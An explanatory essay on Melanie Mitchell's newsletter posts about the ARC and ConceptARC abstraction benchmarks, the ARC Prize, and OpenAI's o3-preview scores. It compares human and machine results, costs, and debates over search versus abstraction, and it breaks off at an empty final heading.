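# Melanie Mitchell's newsletter on ARC, ConceptARC and OpenAI's o3

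## What ARC is and why Mitchell took it up

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who writes a Substack newsletter called *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Since 2023 she has written there about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 grid puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published in 2019 as a test of general intelligence in machines. She and two colleagues also built ConceptARC, an easier relative of ARC, and she later wrote about the very high ARC score that OpenAI's o3-preview model reached in December 2024.

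Mitchell's interest in this sort of puzzle is much older than ARC. On her website she describes her subject as abstraction, analogy-making and reasoning in people and machines, and lists papers going back to the late 1980s. At that time she and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were working on Copycat, a program for letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" ARC puzzles have much the same form, with coloured cells in place of letters. In a 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she called analogy-making "a fundamental mechanism of thought".

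### A task, step by step

Each ARC puzzle, called a task, starts with a few demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an input grid with the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a test input and has to work out the rule from the demonstrations and draw the missing output grid.

In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) taught volunteers the format with a very simple task in which they extended a red line horizontally and a cyan line vertically, and coloured the crossing yellow. An invented version could use a black five-by-five grid. In the first demonstration, the input has a stub of red at the left end of the second row and a stub of cyan at the foot of the fourth column. In the output, red fills the row, cyan fills the column, and the cell where they meet is yellow. That pair alone doesn't show whether yellow marks the crossing or belongs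 in that particular cell, but a second demonstration with the stubs elsewhere does. If the test grid has stubs of red in the fourth row and cyan in the second column, the right answer has four red cells, four cyan, one yellow and sixteen black.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts a task as solved only if the whole output is correct, so a solver who leaves the crossing red gets no credit despite having 24 of the 25 cells right. Most tasks have one test grid, but a few have two or three, and the solver must get all of them right. The solver has three tries per test grid and learns after each try only whether it was right. There are no options to choose from, and the solver must also decide the output's height and width, so a lucky guess is nearly impossible on all but the smallest grids. The final score is the fraction of tasks solved.

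Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with a median of about 9×10, and use ten colours. A task has 3.3 demonstrations on average. Of the 1,000 tasks, Chollet published 400 as a training set and a harder 400 as a public evaluation set, and kept the last 200 private. No task repeats another's rule, so practising on the published ones helps mainly with learning the format and the general ideas the tasks draw on.

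### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The withheld tasks follow from Chollet's complaint about how AI researchers measure progress. They tend to pick a skill, such as chess, and count it as progress when a machine gets good at it. It is reasonable to infer general ability from a person's skill at chess, since nobody is born knowing the game and a good player must have learned it. But a machine can play just as well because its programmers wrote chess knowledge into it, or because it trained on more games than any person could play. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with data, and skill gained this way doesn't show how the system would handle a problem that nobody had prepared it for.

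So he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Take two systems that start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they did not know in advance: the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leaving out its weights, the formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

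generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest program that fits the practice cases is little help in writing the program needed for the later cases. A system therefore scores well if it starts with little prior knowledge, sees few examples, and still masters tasks whose later cases differ greatly from the practice cases.

ARC turns this into a test by holding the bottom of the ratio down. Each task supplies only a handful of examples, which limits experience, and because the evaluation tasks are new to the developers as well as to their programs, nobody can write the answers in beforehand. For prior knowledge Chollet borrowed a list from developmental psychology. Elizabeth Spelke and others hold that people have, from birth or soon after, a few systems of "core knowledge", and ARC is meant to require nothing beyond these:

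- Objects: a patch of connected cells, or of cells of one colour, is a thing. It persists when noise or another object partly covers it, and it can push or stop other things by touching them.
- Small numbers: counting, sorting and comparing, with quantities below about ten.
- Simple geometry and topology: lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, inside and outside, copying.
- Goals: some tasks are easier to read as an agent making its way somewhere. Chollet thought this useful but perhaps not necessary, and Mitchell leaves it out when she lists what ARC assumes.

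Language, arrows, cats and dogs, and anything else that people have to learn are all excluded.

Chollet acknowledged that ARC fell short of his theory. An ARC score is the fraction of tasks solved and doesn't measure generalization difficulty. He had no evidence that doing well on ARC predicts doing well at anything else. With only 1,000 tasks, some of them probably overlapping in concept, he worried that a program might find shortcuts that "solve the tasks without featuring intelligence", and he planned public contests partly to expose them. His definition also leaves out computation. He mentions that efficiency in computing time and energy could be added, but without it, a system that spends a fortune on each puzzle isn't penalized. Both shortcuts and cost mattered a great deal once scores rose.

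### Mitchell's case for ARC

Mitchell (2023) begins *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of AI. The workshop's organisers hoped to find out how machines could use language, solve problems, improve themselves, and form abstractions and concepts. Mitchell sees enormous progress on language and problem-solving but much less on concepts, and she calls forming and abstracting concepts the field's most important open problem.

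Mitchell's example of a concept is "on top of". The simplest use is literal, as in a cat on top of a television. But people also speak of being on top of their work, at the top of a social hierarchy, or singing at the top of their voice, and a listener who has never met one of these uses can usually follow it. Mitchell defines a concept as this capacity to keep producing new versions of an idea, and thinks analogy drives it. She quotes Hofstadter, who wrote that "a concept is a package of analogies". The AI systems of early 2023 had trouble even with the literal use. The image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion got the arrangement wrong when asked for a television on top of a cat, and ChatGPT and GPT-3 failed on a question about a stack of objects.

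A reader commented under the post that GPT-4, released shortly after it, answered the stack question correctly. The prompt described a cat, a laptop, a television and an apple piled up in that order, with the apple then moved to the bottom, and GPT-4's answer was that the television was on top. The reader added that one success on one prompt is weak evidence that a model has a general concept. One failure is also weak evidence that it lacks the concept, so Mitchell's argument needed more systematic tests.

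AI researchers had studied abstraction in artificial puzzle worlds before ARC. Mitchell liked ARC because it is open-ended (a rule can be almost anything a person could express in coloured cells), yet its maker states exactly what prior knowledge it requires. Each task also gives only a few examples, which is often all people get in real life. In one of the harder tasks she shows, the solver must colour L-shaped objects blue, U-shaped ones pink and h-shaped ones red, whatever their size, position or rotation. To do that, a solver has to see connected cells as objects and then see what two objects have in common when hardly any of their cells match. She thought a system that could solve ARC tasks in general would be a significant step toward humanlike abstraction in the real world. Chollet (2023) recommended her post on Twitter on 1 March of that year.

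The hope assumes that a system that solves the tasks will have done so by forming the concepts. Mitchell did not defend this assumption at any length in 2023, and the best program of the time was already a small-scale counterexample. In 2020 Chollet ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 913 teams entered. The organisers scored entries on the private set, 100 of the 200 withheld tasks, and the winning program solved about 20% of those 100. Its author had written a library of grid operations by hand, with functions such as "Move" and "count", and the program searched for a combination of them that turned every demonstration input into its output. Mitchell objected that nothing in this method forms an abstract concept, and she reports that even the makers of the best programs doubted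 it would generalize broadly.

Chollet might have been less bothered than Mitchell by the search itself, since his own sketch of a future ARC solver also describes a program that generates candidate transformations and keeps the ones that fit. But he wanted the building blocks to capture core knowledge in a far more abstract and reusable form, and he regarded that as the hard part. Mitchell was suspicious of the search itself, and that became a larger issue as contestants found better ways to search.

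### How well people do

A score of 20% is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. In 2019 Chollet had results from only three people, all with high IQs, and at least one of them had solved each task. He added that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation set without training, but nobody had tested this.

Johnson and colleagues at New York University ran the first proper study. They recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them ten tasks from a pool of 40, with three tries per task. On average people solved 83.8%, taking about three minutes a task, and "84%" then circulated as the human level on ARC. But the pool came from the easier training set, and the team had further restricted it to tasks with a single test grid and an output no larger than 15×15. The Kaggle winner solved 57.5% of these 40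 tasks, compared with about a fifth of the private set. Its author had the training tasks to work from, which must explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the selected tasks were also easier. Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, called the 84% "likely an overestimate" for the harder sets.

She was right. *H-ARC*, a 2024 paper by LeGris, Vong and colleagues at the same university, tested all 800 published tasks on 1,729 people, with about ten or twelve people per task. With three tries, people averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the public evaluation set.

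| People's average score | Training set | Public evaluation set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One try | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two tries | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three tries | 76.2% | 64.2% |

About a quarter of the people assigned evaluation tasks dropped out before finishing, so the 64.2% could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on whether one assumes they would have failed or solved the tasks they skipped. People also varied widely, with a third solving every evaluation task they tried and a sixth solving none. All but 10 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person, so hardly any are beyond ordinary people. "Human level" on the public evaluation set can therefore mean 48%, 64% or nearly 99%, depending on whether it refers to the average person's first try, the average person with three tries, or the best of about ten people. Neither study tested people on the private set, so any comparison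 between people and the Kaggle winner's 20% is loose, though the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

### What she expected of language models

Readers kept asking Mitchell whether large language models could already solve these puzzles, and in early 2023 she answered no. She wrote that ARC tasks are visual, while models such as GPT-3 took only text, and that describing the grids to them in English would mean doing a good part of the solving. She still tried this with a simple task, and both ChatGPT and GPT-3 got it wrong. She acknowledged that larger models might improve and that models that take both images and text might eventually solve such problems, "but I remain skeptical".

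The point about vision was the weaker part of this. Each cell of an ARC grid holds one of ten symbols, so anyone can type the grid out as rows of numbers without giving away the rule. LeGris and colleagues cite a result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, which received the grids in this form with minimal prompting. It solved 20.7% of a sample of 150 public evaluation tasks in two tries. A general-purpose model therefore scored about the same percentage as the Kaggle winner, though on a different set of tasks.

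Her doubt about size held up better. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on ARC's first successor, reports that developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best ARC score from any system was still around 34%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark, reported that even in March 2026 the newest models did poorly on ARC when they had to answer without reasoning first. Her post did not consider that a trained model might spend far more computation on each puzzle when asked to solve it, which researchers call inference-time compute. o3-preview overturned her scepticism in less than two years if she was doubting language models altogether, but her scepticism has survived if it was only about larger models of the same kind.

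## ConceptARC and the million-dollar prize, 2023–2024

In her first post on ARC, Mitchell said that her group was working on it too. That work became ConceptARC, which she built with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard, also at the Santa Fe Institute. ConceptARC addresses an assumption that her post had not defended, that a system that solves the tasks must have formed the concepts.

### Why one solved task proves little

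Suppose each demonstration in a task shows red and blue squares, and the output is a single cell in whichever colour has more squares. The task's maker intended the solver to count the squares. But if the squares are all the same size, the colour with more squares also covers more cells, so a program that only compares areas will get the test grid right. Nobody would notice that the program wasn't counting until it was given a task with three small red squares next to one large blue one.

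In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) criticised ARC because Chollet had not organised its tasks by concept. A solver that gets one counting task right may not be able to count in other tasks, and its overall score doesn't show whether it can. Machine learning researchers usually split examples at random into a training set and a test set, but this doesn't help much, because a shortcut that works on one set tends to work on the other. Odouard and Mitchell had already studied this problem with RAVEN, a collection of puzzles in the style of an IQ test. Some programs had outscored people on RAVEN, but when Odouard and Mitchell tested those programs on variations of particular concepts, they found evidence that the programs had not learned the concepts in any general form.

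Their remedy was to write many tasks around one concept and make them as different from each other as they could. A shortcut might solve one or two tasks in such a group but is unlikely to solve most of them. They also wanted easier tasks. Many ARC tasks are hard even for people, and if machines fail nearly all of them, no one can tell from the score whether they are making any progress on the basic concepts.

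ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, among them Copy, Count, Inside and Outside, Same and Different, and Extend To Boundary. Each concept has ten new tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 30 test grids per concept and 480 altogether. In one sameness task, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in another, only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both parts if they are identical but only the left one if they aren't. The team wrote all the tasks by hand because they doubted that a program could produce variations this diverse unless it already had the understanding of the concept that the benchmark was meant to test.

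### The 2023 results

The team recruited 482 people online and dropped 67 of them for failing very simple check tasks or for giving empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers. The remaining 415 each did about 17 tasks and saw only one test grid from each. The team also ran the top two programs from the 2020 Kaggle contest. The first-place program searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, and the second-place program used 50. The team also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which received the grids as rows of numbers. People and machines all had three attempts at each test grid.

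| Test grids solved | People | Kaggle first place | Kaggle second place | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16 concepts | 91% | 51% | 28% | 19% |
| Extend To Boundary | 93% | 77% | 47% | 7% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 27% | 23% |

In the two bottom rows, people find extending a line to the edge and copying an object about equally easy, but the first-place program scores 77% on the first and 23% on the second, plausibly because its library of operations happens to suit one concept better than the other. Neither an overall score nor the ARC score would show this difference. The two Kaggle programs were only two points apart on ARC (21% and 19%), but they are 23 points apart on the easier tasks.

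Excluding the inattentive participants raises the human average somewhat, though it would still have been around 78% even if all 67 of them had scored zero. No participant worked through a whole concept group, but because the team assigned tasks at random, the average person could expect to get about nine in ten right on most of the groups.

People and programs also made different kinds of mistakes. In one Copy task, a participant put the copy in the right place but deleted the original, which counts as a failure even though the person had obviously understood what to copy and where. Moskvichev and colleagues found many human errors like this, and others that came from carelessness or giving up. The programs' wrong answers were much harder to understand. The benchmark also has flaws. A few tasks have more than one reasonable answer, and in a few others the right answer is the same as the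 input, which a program can submit without understanding anything.

The GPT-4 column is out of date, and even in 2023 it understated what the model could do. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and a solved example, and its score rose from 19% to 33%. They also tested GPT-4V, which accepts images, on the 48 simplest test grids. It got at best 25% of them right, compared with 69% for GPT-4 working from text and 95% for people. The model did much worse with images than with text, although Mitchell had suggested earlier that year that language models were at a disadvantage because ARC is visual. By late 2026, according to *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B got 87% on ConceptARC, though it may have seen the tasks in training.

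### The ARC Prize

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, head of AI at the software company Zapier, announced the ARC Prize, an annual contest with more than $1 million in prize money. "AGI [artificial general intelligence] progress has stalled. New ideas are needed," they wrote. They offered $500,000 for a program that solved at least 85% of the 100 tasks in the private set. The program had to finish within 12 hours and run without internet access, which ruled out the large commercial models. Contestants also had to release their code.

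Mitchell wasn't sure why the prize threshold was set at 85%, though it was close to the 84% often given as the human level. The 84% figure came from easy tasks, so the organisers were in effect asking for performance above the human average.

The organisers also renamed the corpus "ARC-AGI". In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell wrote that she disliked the term AGI and didn't think solving ARC was necessarily "the golden ticket" to it. Her objection is fair, given what Chollet had admitted about ARC in 2019.

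### Greenblatt's method

A week after the announcement, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research posted on Twitter that his colleague Ryan Greenblatt had reached 51% with GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of that spring. The best earlier score was 34%. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes the method, which goes through these steps for each task:

1. GPT-4o receives the grids as images and in several text formats, including lists of connected shapes and of the cells that change between input and output. The prompt also contains worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, which Greenblatt wrote by hand. It runs to about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words), roughly the length of a 50-page thesis by Mitchell's estimate.
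2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule and writes a Python program that carries it out. Greenblatt has it do this about 5,000 times.
3. An ordinary computer runs the programs on the demonstrations, where the right outputs are known. If few or none of them get every demonstration right, Greenblatt selects the 12 that come closest.
4. GPT-4o sees where the output of each of these 12 differs from the correct one and tries to fix the program. This produces about 3,000 revised programs, with more attempts going to the nearest misses.
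5. The programs that now get every demonstration right vote on the test grid, and the three most common outputs become the three answers.

With this approach, Greenblatt solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the public evaluation set (an earlier, buggy run had given 51%) and 72% of 100 training tasks. He puts the standard error at about five percentage points because the samples are small.

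### Public and private scores

Shlegeris and Greenblatt had mixed up two sets of tasks in the announcement. The old record of 34% came from the private set, while the 51% came from public tasks. Commenters under Greenblatt's post pointed out that the method behind the 34% had scored about 52% on the public evaluation set, so the two methods were about level on the only set where anybody could compare them. Greenblatt agreed and wrote that he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known.

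The mistake was easy to make, because Chollet had intended the two sets to be equally difficult. In practice they weren't, probably in part because contestants could study the public tasks and adjust their programs to them, which doesn't help with tasks they have never seen. The private tasks may also be harder. A commenter quoted Chollet as saying that he wrote them last, that they were more varied, and that he had never calibrated the sets against each other.

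Greenblatt's method couldn't enter the main contest because it needed the internet to reach GPT-4o and took far more than 12 hours. But the organisers kept a second leaderboard for such systems. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* says this leaderboard used 100 tasks from the semi-private set. Greenblatt scored 43% on it with 2,048 programs per task, according to ARC Prize. This largely answers the suspicion that GPT-4o had simply memorised the public tasks, which had been on the internet for years. The leaders of the main contest had also reached 43% by then, but on the private set, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

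### MindsAI's method

Those leaders were MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole. They had set the 34% record in 2023 and still led with 43% on 2 August 2024, when ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 5* (2024) came out. They had not published their method, so Mitchell pieced it together from interviews and podcasts.

The team takes a pretrained language model and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training, on ARC tasks. The 400 training tasks are far too few for this, so the team uses a program to generate many variations of them. More unusually, the system also fine-tunes the model on each new task before answering, using variations of that task's demonstrations. Rotating and mirroring the grids, for example, gives eight versions of a task, and swapping colours gives many more, so three demonstrations can become hundreds.

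Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) at MIT later published a study of the same general technique, which they call test-time training. They found that a model using it reached up to six times the accuracy on ARC of a model that had only ordinary fine-tuning, so training on ARC-like tasks beforehand can't explain all of the gain.

Mitchell thought MindsAI had raised its score from 34% to 43% largely by using more computation, and she treated its method, like Greenblatt's, as enormous search. "Search" is slightly inaccurate, since by her own account the extra computation went into generating examples and fine-tuning on them.

 

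Mitchell made a better complaint that December in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), where she listed among ARC's assumptions that a solver should need little or no training on ARC itself. Training a model on thousands of generated ARC tasks plainly violates that assumption, and it resembles what Chollet called buying skill with data. The second round of fine-tuning is harder to dismiss, because the model learns a new task from that task's few demonstrations, which is what ARC requires.

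### Does better abstraction need less search?

Mitchell doubted that Greenblatt's method did any abstraction at all, and she compared it with chess. Chess programs get much of their strength from searching huge numbers of moves, while good human players search far less because they recognise the kind of position and the sort of plan that suits it. She argued that the better a solver is at abstraction, the less it has to search. She would be disappointed if brute-force search solved ARC.

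Greenblatt's figures fit the general claim. Each doubling of the number of programs added only about three percentage points, while better prompts and better descriptions of the grids did far more. His mix of prompts reached 37% with about 5,000 programs, and he estimated that his first prompt alone would have needed 43,000. Revision then raised the score from 37% to 50%, which would otherwise have taken about 100,000 programs with his best prompt. But much of the insight that replaced search was Greenblatt's own. Revision reduces the search needed by using feedback about errors, which doesn't require a better grasp of the concept.

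It doesn't follow that a system which searches a lot isn't abstracting. Greenblatt's case for his method starts from Chollet's remark that language models are "not actually learning anything" when people use them. He sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- Scoring 50% on ARC takes at least a little learning on each task.
- Picking the best of some 6,000 programs doesn't count as learning.
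- Language models never learn while in use.

Greenblatt accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. He defends the second by arguing that selection only works if the candidates are already close to right, and that selecting from random Python programs would fail. Picking one candidate out of 8,000 improves the odds by a factor of 8,000 at most, while there are 10^100 ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid. Nearly all of those are absurd, and GPT-4o and the prompt must be mainly responsible for ruling them out. The first claim is weaker, since a model could in principle rely on rules it had learned in training. Greenblatt also allows that some brute-force methods might solve ARC without any interesting learning.

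Some of the search also made up for weaknesses that have little to do with abstraction. GPT-4o misread the colours in any image of a grid larger than 12×12, and its programs were often off by one cell. But when a reader of Redwood Research's blog asked what held the method back most, the reply was that the model failed to identify the pattern and reason it through. That is closer to Mitchell's diagnosis.

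Another reader there said that a search of fewer than 500 programs would help change their mind. Greenblatt replied that an improved method had scored 36% on public tasks with about 256 programs. In December 2024 Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, scored 53.6% on the semi-private set with at most 500 programs per task, according to ARC Prize. Berman used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repeatedly generate new programs from the most successful ones. The same model solved only 14% without this method, so most of the score still depended on search, but the search was much smaller than six months earlier.

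The number of programs is therefore at best a rough guide to abstraction, because improvements in the model's vision, coding or feedback also reduce it. ConceptARC suggests a more direct test. Greenblatt's programs are in ordinary Python, so anyone could read one to see whether it counts the squares or compares their areas. Another option is to run the whole method on ten variations of the same concept. Mitchell doesn't report trying either in her post, though she later examined the rules that newer models gave for their answers.

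### Goodhart's law

Mitchell was glad the prize brought attention to abstraction, but she worried about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. With $500,000 at stake, contestants would look for whatever raised the score on 100 particular tasks, and might neglect the abilities those tasks were meant to measure. The old record-holder scored about 52% on public tasks but 34% on private ones, which was probably an early case of this, at least in part. She hoped the organisers would keep changing the private tasks. That would expose programs that had adapted to a fixed set, but a model drilled on ARC-style puzzles in general would be just as well prepared for the new ones.

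Greenblatt shared much of this worry. He thought ARC was probably a poor measure of progress toward the most consequential kinds of AI, because people could greatly raise the score through work that might not carry over to more realistic tasks. But he disagreed about the limits on computation. He argued that a method that costs ten times as much as human labour will probably cost far less within a few years, so a contest that excludes it gives up some advance warning. He saw an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially raise ARC scores.

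## The December 2024 post on o3

Six months later, ARC scores jumped, as Greenblatt had thought likely. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, and the ARC Prize team presented o3's ARC results at the same event. The team had tested an early version, o3-preview, which OpenAI never released. Mitchell's post on the results, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, is dated 23 December in her newsletter's archive.

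Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives results for two settings. The model made six independent attempts, called samples, at each task in one setting and 1,024 in the other. Mitchell understood the final answer to be the grid that the model produced most often.

| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
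| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

The best earlier score on the semi-private set was Berman's 53.6%, and OpenAI's own o1-preview had managed 18%.

### What the scores cost

OpenAI didn't disclose the cost of the larger runs, so people estimated it from the smaller ones. ARC Prize first put the cost of six samples at about $20 a task. The larger setting used 1,024 samples, about 171 times as many, so it should have cost about $3,400 a task, or $340,000 for the 100 semi-private tasks. Mitchell wrote that the whole evaluation cost over $1 million, which she called a lot of money for "100 little puzzles". Her total fits the 400 public tasks better. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied the $6,677 cost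 of the smaller public run by 172, ARC Prize's figure for how many times more computation the larger run used, and got $1,148,444. This is probably too high, because the larger public run used only about 86 times as many tokens, which would have cost about $570,000 at the same price per token.

ARC Prize has since revised its estimates twice. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised the estimate for the smaller setting to $200 a task. On that basis, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that the larger setting cost about $30,000 a task (*ARC-AGI-2* gives $20,000). In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro, and the semi-private figures are now $26 and $4,560 a task. All these estimates use the list prices of other models, and OpenAI's actual spending remains unknown. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly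 $5 a task.

### How much 100 tasks can show

The semi-private set is also small, with only 100 tasks. If they are a random sample of the tasks Chollet might have written, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/100). The 95% margin is about twice that, or 8 percentage points either way for the 75.7% score and 6 for the 87.5%. Four times as many tasks would halve these margins. The higher score is compatible with anything from about 81% to 94%, so o3-preview might not beat the 85% prize threshold on a fresh set of tasks. Its lead over Berman is much too large to be due to chance. Mitchell thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions, and these margins support her view.

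### Three assumptions about ARC

Mitchell was more interested in how the programs got their scores. She listed three assumptions that had attracted her to ARC, all from Chollet's 2019 paper, and compared them with o3 and the top programs in the 2024 contest.

| Assumption | Best 2024 contest programs | o3-preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or no training on ARC | Fine-tuned on many generated ARC-style tasks | Trained on 300 of the 400 public training tasks |
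| A few demonstrations per task | Multiplied the demonstrations and fine-tuned on them | Apparently used them as they were |
| Little computation per task | About $0.10 a task | About $20 or $3,400 a task |

The contest had ended in November, and nobody had won the grand prize, which was then $600,000. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that MindsAI had the top score, 55.5%, but wouldn't release its code, so first place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training. Mitchell was surprised that such methods did so well, and a bit disappointed. She suggested calling the results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that large amounts of data and computation work better than building knowledge into a system.

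o3-preview seems to fit the first assumption better than the contest programs do. Contestants could use 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks, while OpenAI used 300 of Chollet's own. Chollet had published those tasks for solvers to learn from, so Mitchell's version of the assumption is stricter than his. OpenAI staff said at the time that the ARC tasks were a tiny part of o3's training data and that the company had done no separate fine-tuning on them. But ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them. Mitchell asked in a footnote whether o3 would do as well without this training, and Ord (2025) pointed out the following April that OpenAI still hadn't published a comparison.

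The third assumption counts more against o3 than against the contest programs. Mitchell faulted those programs for generating many candidate answers, but the contest's servers limited each entry to about $10 of computation for 100 tasks. That figure excludes the teams' earlier spending on training, but is still far less than a person would charge. Chollet and colleagues concluded from the contest that a score now means little unless the budget is reported with it, since any method based on search can score higher with more search. They estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, which would cost several million dollars.

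### Inference-time compute

Mitchell explained where the money went by comparing four systems. A neural network that recognises handwritten characters takes a lot of computation to train but then classifies a new character almost instantly. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no training. It used a scoring formula written by people to search through enormous numbers of positions during the game. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, did a lot of both training and search. It learned from games against itself which moves looked promising, then searched among those moves while playing.

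Mitchell grouped o1 and o3 with AlphaGo as systems that use inference-time compute. Both o1 and o3 start from a trained language model and use this compute to generate a long chain of reasoning before answering, with each step influencing the next. On the semi-private tasks, o3-preview generated about 55,000 tokens per sample. Ord compared the total for a single task, about 43 million words, to the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

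Mitchell had written on Bluesky that solving ARC "by brute-force compute" defeated its purpose. In the newsletter post she withdrew the phrase in favor of "heuristic search", in which a trained network supplies good guesses about where to look. Brute force means trying possibilities without any sense of which are promising, whereas o3's language model generates its reasoning in an "intelligent" way.

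She was right to withdraw it, though the returns on the extra computation do look poor. Going from six samples to 1,024, about 7.4 doublings, added 11.8 percentage points, or 1.6 points per doubling. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord calls exponential growth in computation for steady gains the characteristic sign of brute force, but adds that refined methods sometimes show the same pattern. Taking the most common answer also limits how much extra samples can help. Greenblatt could pick out a rare correct program because he could run it on the demonstrations. In a vote, a correct grid that turns up once in 1,024 samples loses to a wrong one that turns up fifty times. If o3-preview did answer by vote, the correct grid must have been its most common answer, or close to it, on almost nine tasks in ten.

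### Chollet and Lambert on how o3 works

OpenAI had revealed little about how o3 produces each sample. Chollet speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, somewhat as DeepMind's game-playing programs search through moves, while a second model evaluates which chains to continue. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected this in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter post from the day of the announcement. He thought o3 was a single language model that writes one chain from start to finish. He thought OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and had added only the vote over samples.

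Lambert used o3's cost to argue that it could work without a hidden search. At about $5,000 a task and o1's price of $60 per million tokens, o3 would have written some 80 million tokens per task. No model of the time could produce that many in one pass, which gave reason to suspect a search. But divided among 1,024 samples, the total comes to about 78,000 tokens each, or 55,000 by ARC Prize's own token count, and one model can write that much in a single pass. Lambert added that OpenAI employees had described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning.

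Mitchell didn't know who was right. Lambert's account seems more likely because it explains the token counts without assuming any extra components, although the counts don't rule out a search. In January 2025 ARC Prize itself classed o1 at its low setting as using no search. If Lambert is right about o3, even "heuristic search" describes it only loosely, since a single model would be trying an idea in writing, dropping it and trying another.

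### Chollet's case for a breakthrough

Chollet, who had argued for years that language models could not do this, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model applies it. This works well on familiar problems, but for a new kind of problem the model has to assemble a new program from the parts it has. ARC tests this ability, and GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020. Four years later, after an enormous increase in scale, GPT-4o scored 5%. Chollet concluded that o3 could recombine its existing knowledge while working on a task, with the chain of reasoning serving as the new program.

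The claim doesn't depend on his guess about search. A model that works out a rule it has never seen by writing out its reasoning has adapted to a new task, whether or not a second model supervises it. o3-preview also did this with a very simple prompt, so little of the insight behind its score could have come from whoever wrote the prompt, whereas Greenblatt supplied much of the insight behind his.

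Chollet overstated the case when he wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Greenblatt's search had already raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, and Chollet and colleagues themselves estimated that a similar method could reach 85%. But that would cost millions of dollars, compared with a few hundred thousand for o3-preview, and would still need a hand-built procedure.

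Ord objected instead that OpenAI never tested o1 and o3 at the same cost, so some of the improvement might only reflect higher spending. After the March 2025 price revision, he thought that o3 was barely above o1's trend and that the training on ARC tasks could easily explain the difference. His argument relied on the estimate of $200 a task. At the current $26, o3 is back about where it was on the original chart, where Ord had thought it looked better than o1 for the money.

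Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. It failed some tasks that people find very easy, and he expected it to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was then in preparation. He also saw two weaknesses in programs written in natural language. A computer can't run them to check whether they work, and he believed o3 had to learn to write them from examples that people had labelled. He thought ARC had little left to measure, noting that a large combination of low-compute contest programs could by then score 81% on the private set.

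### Would the concepts carry over?

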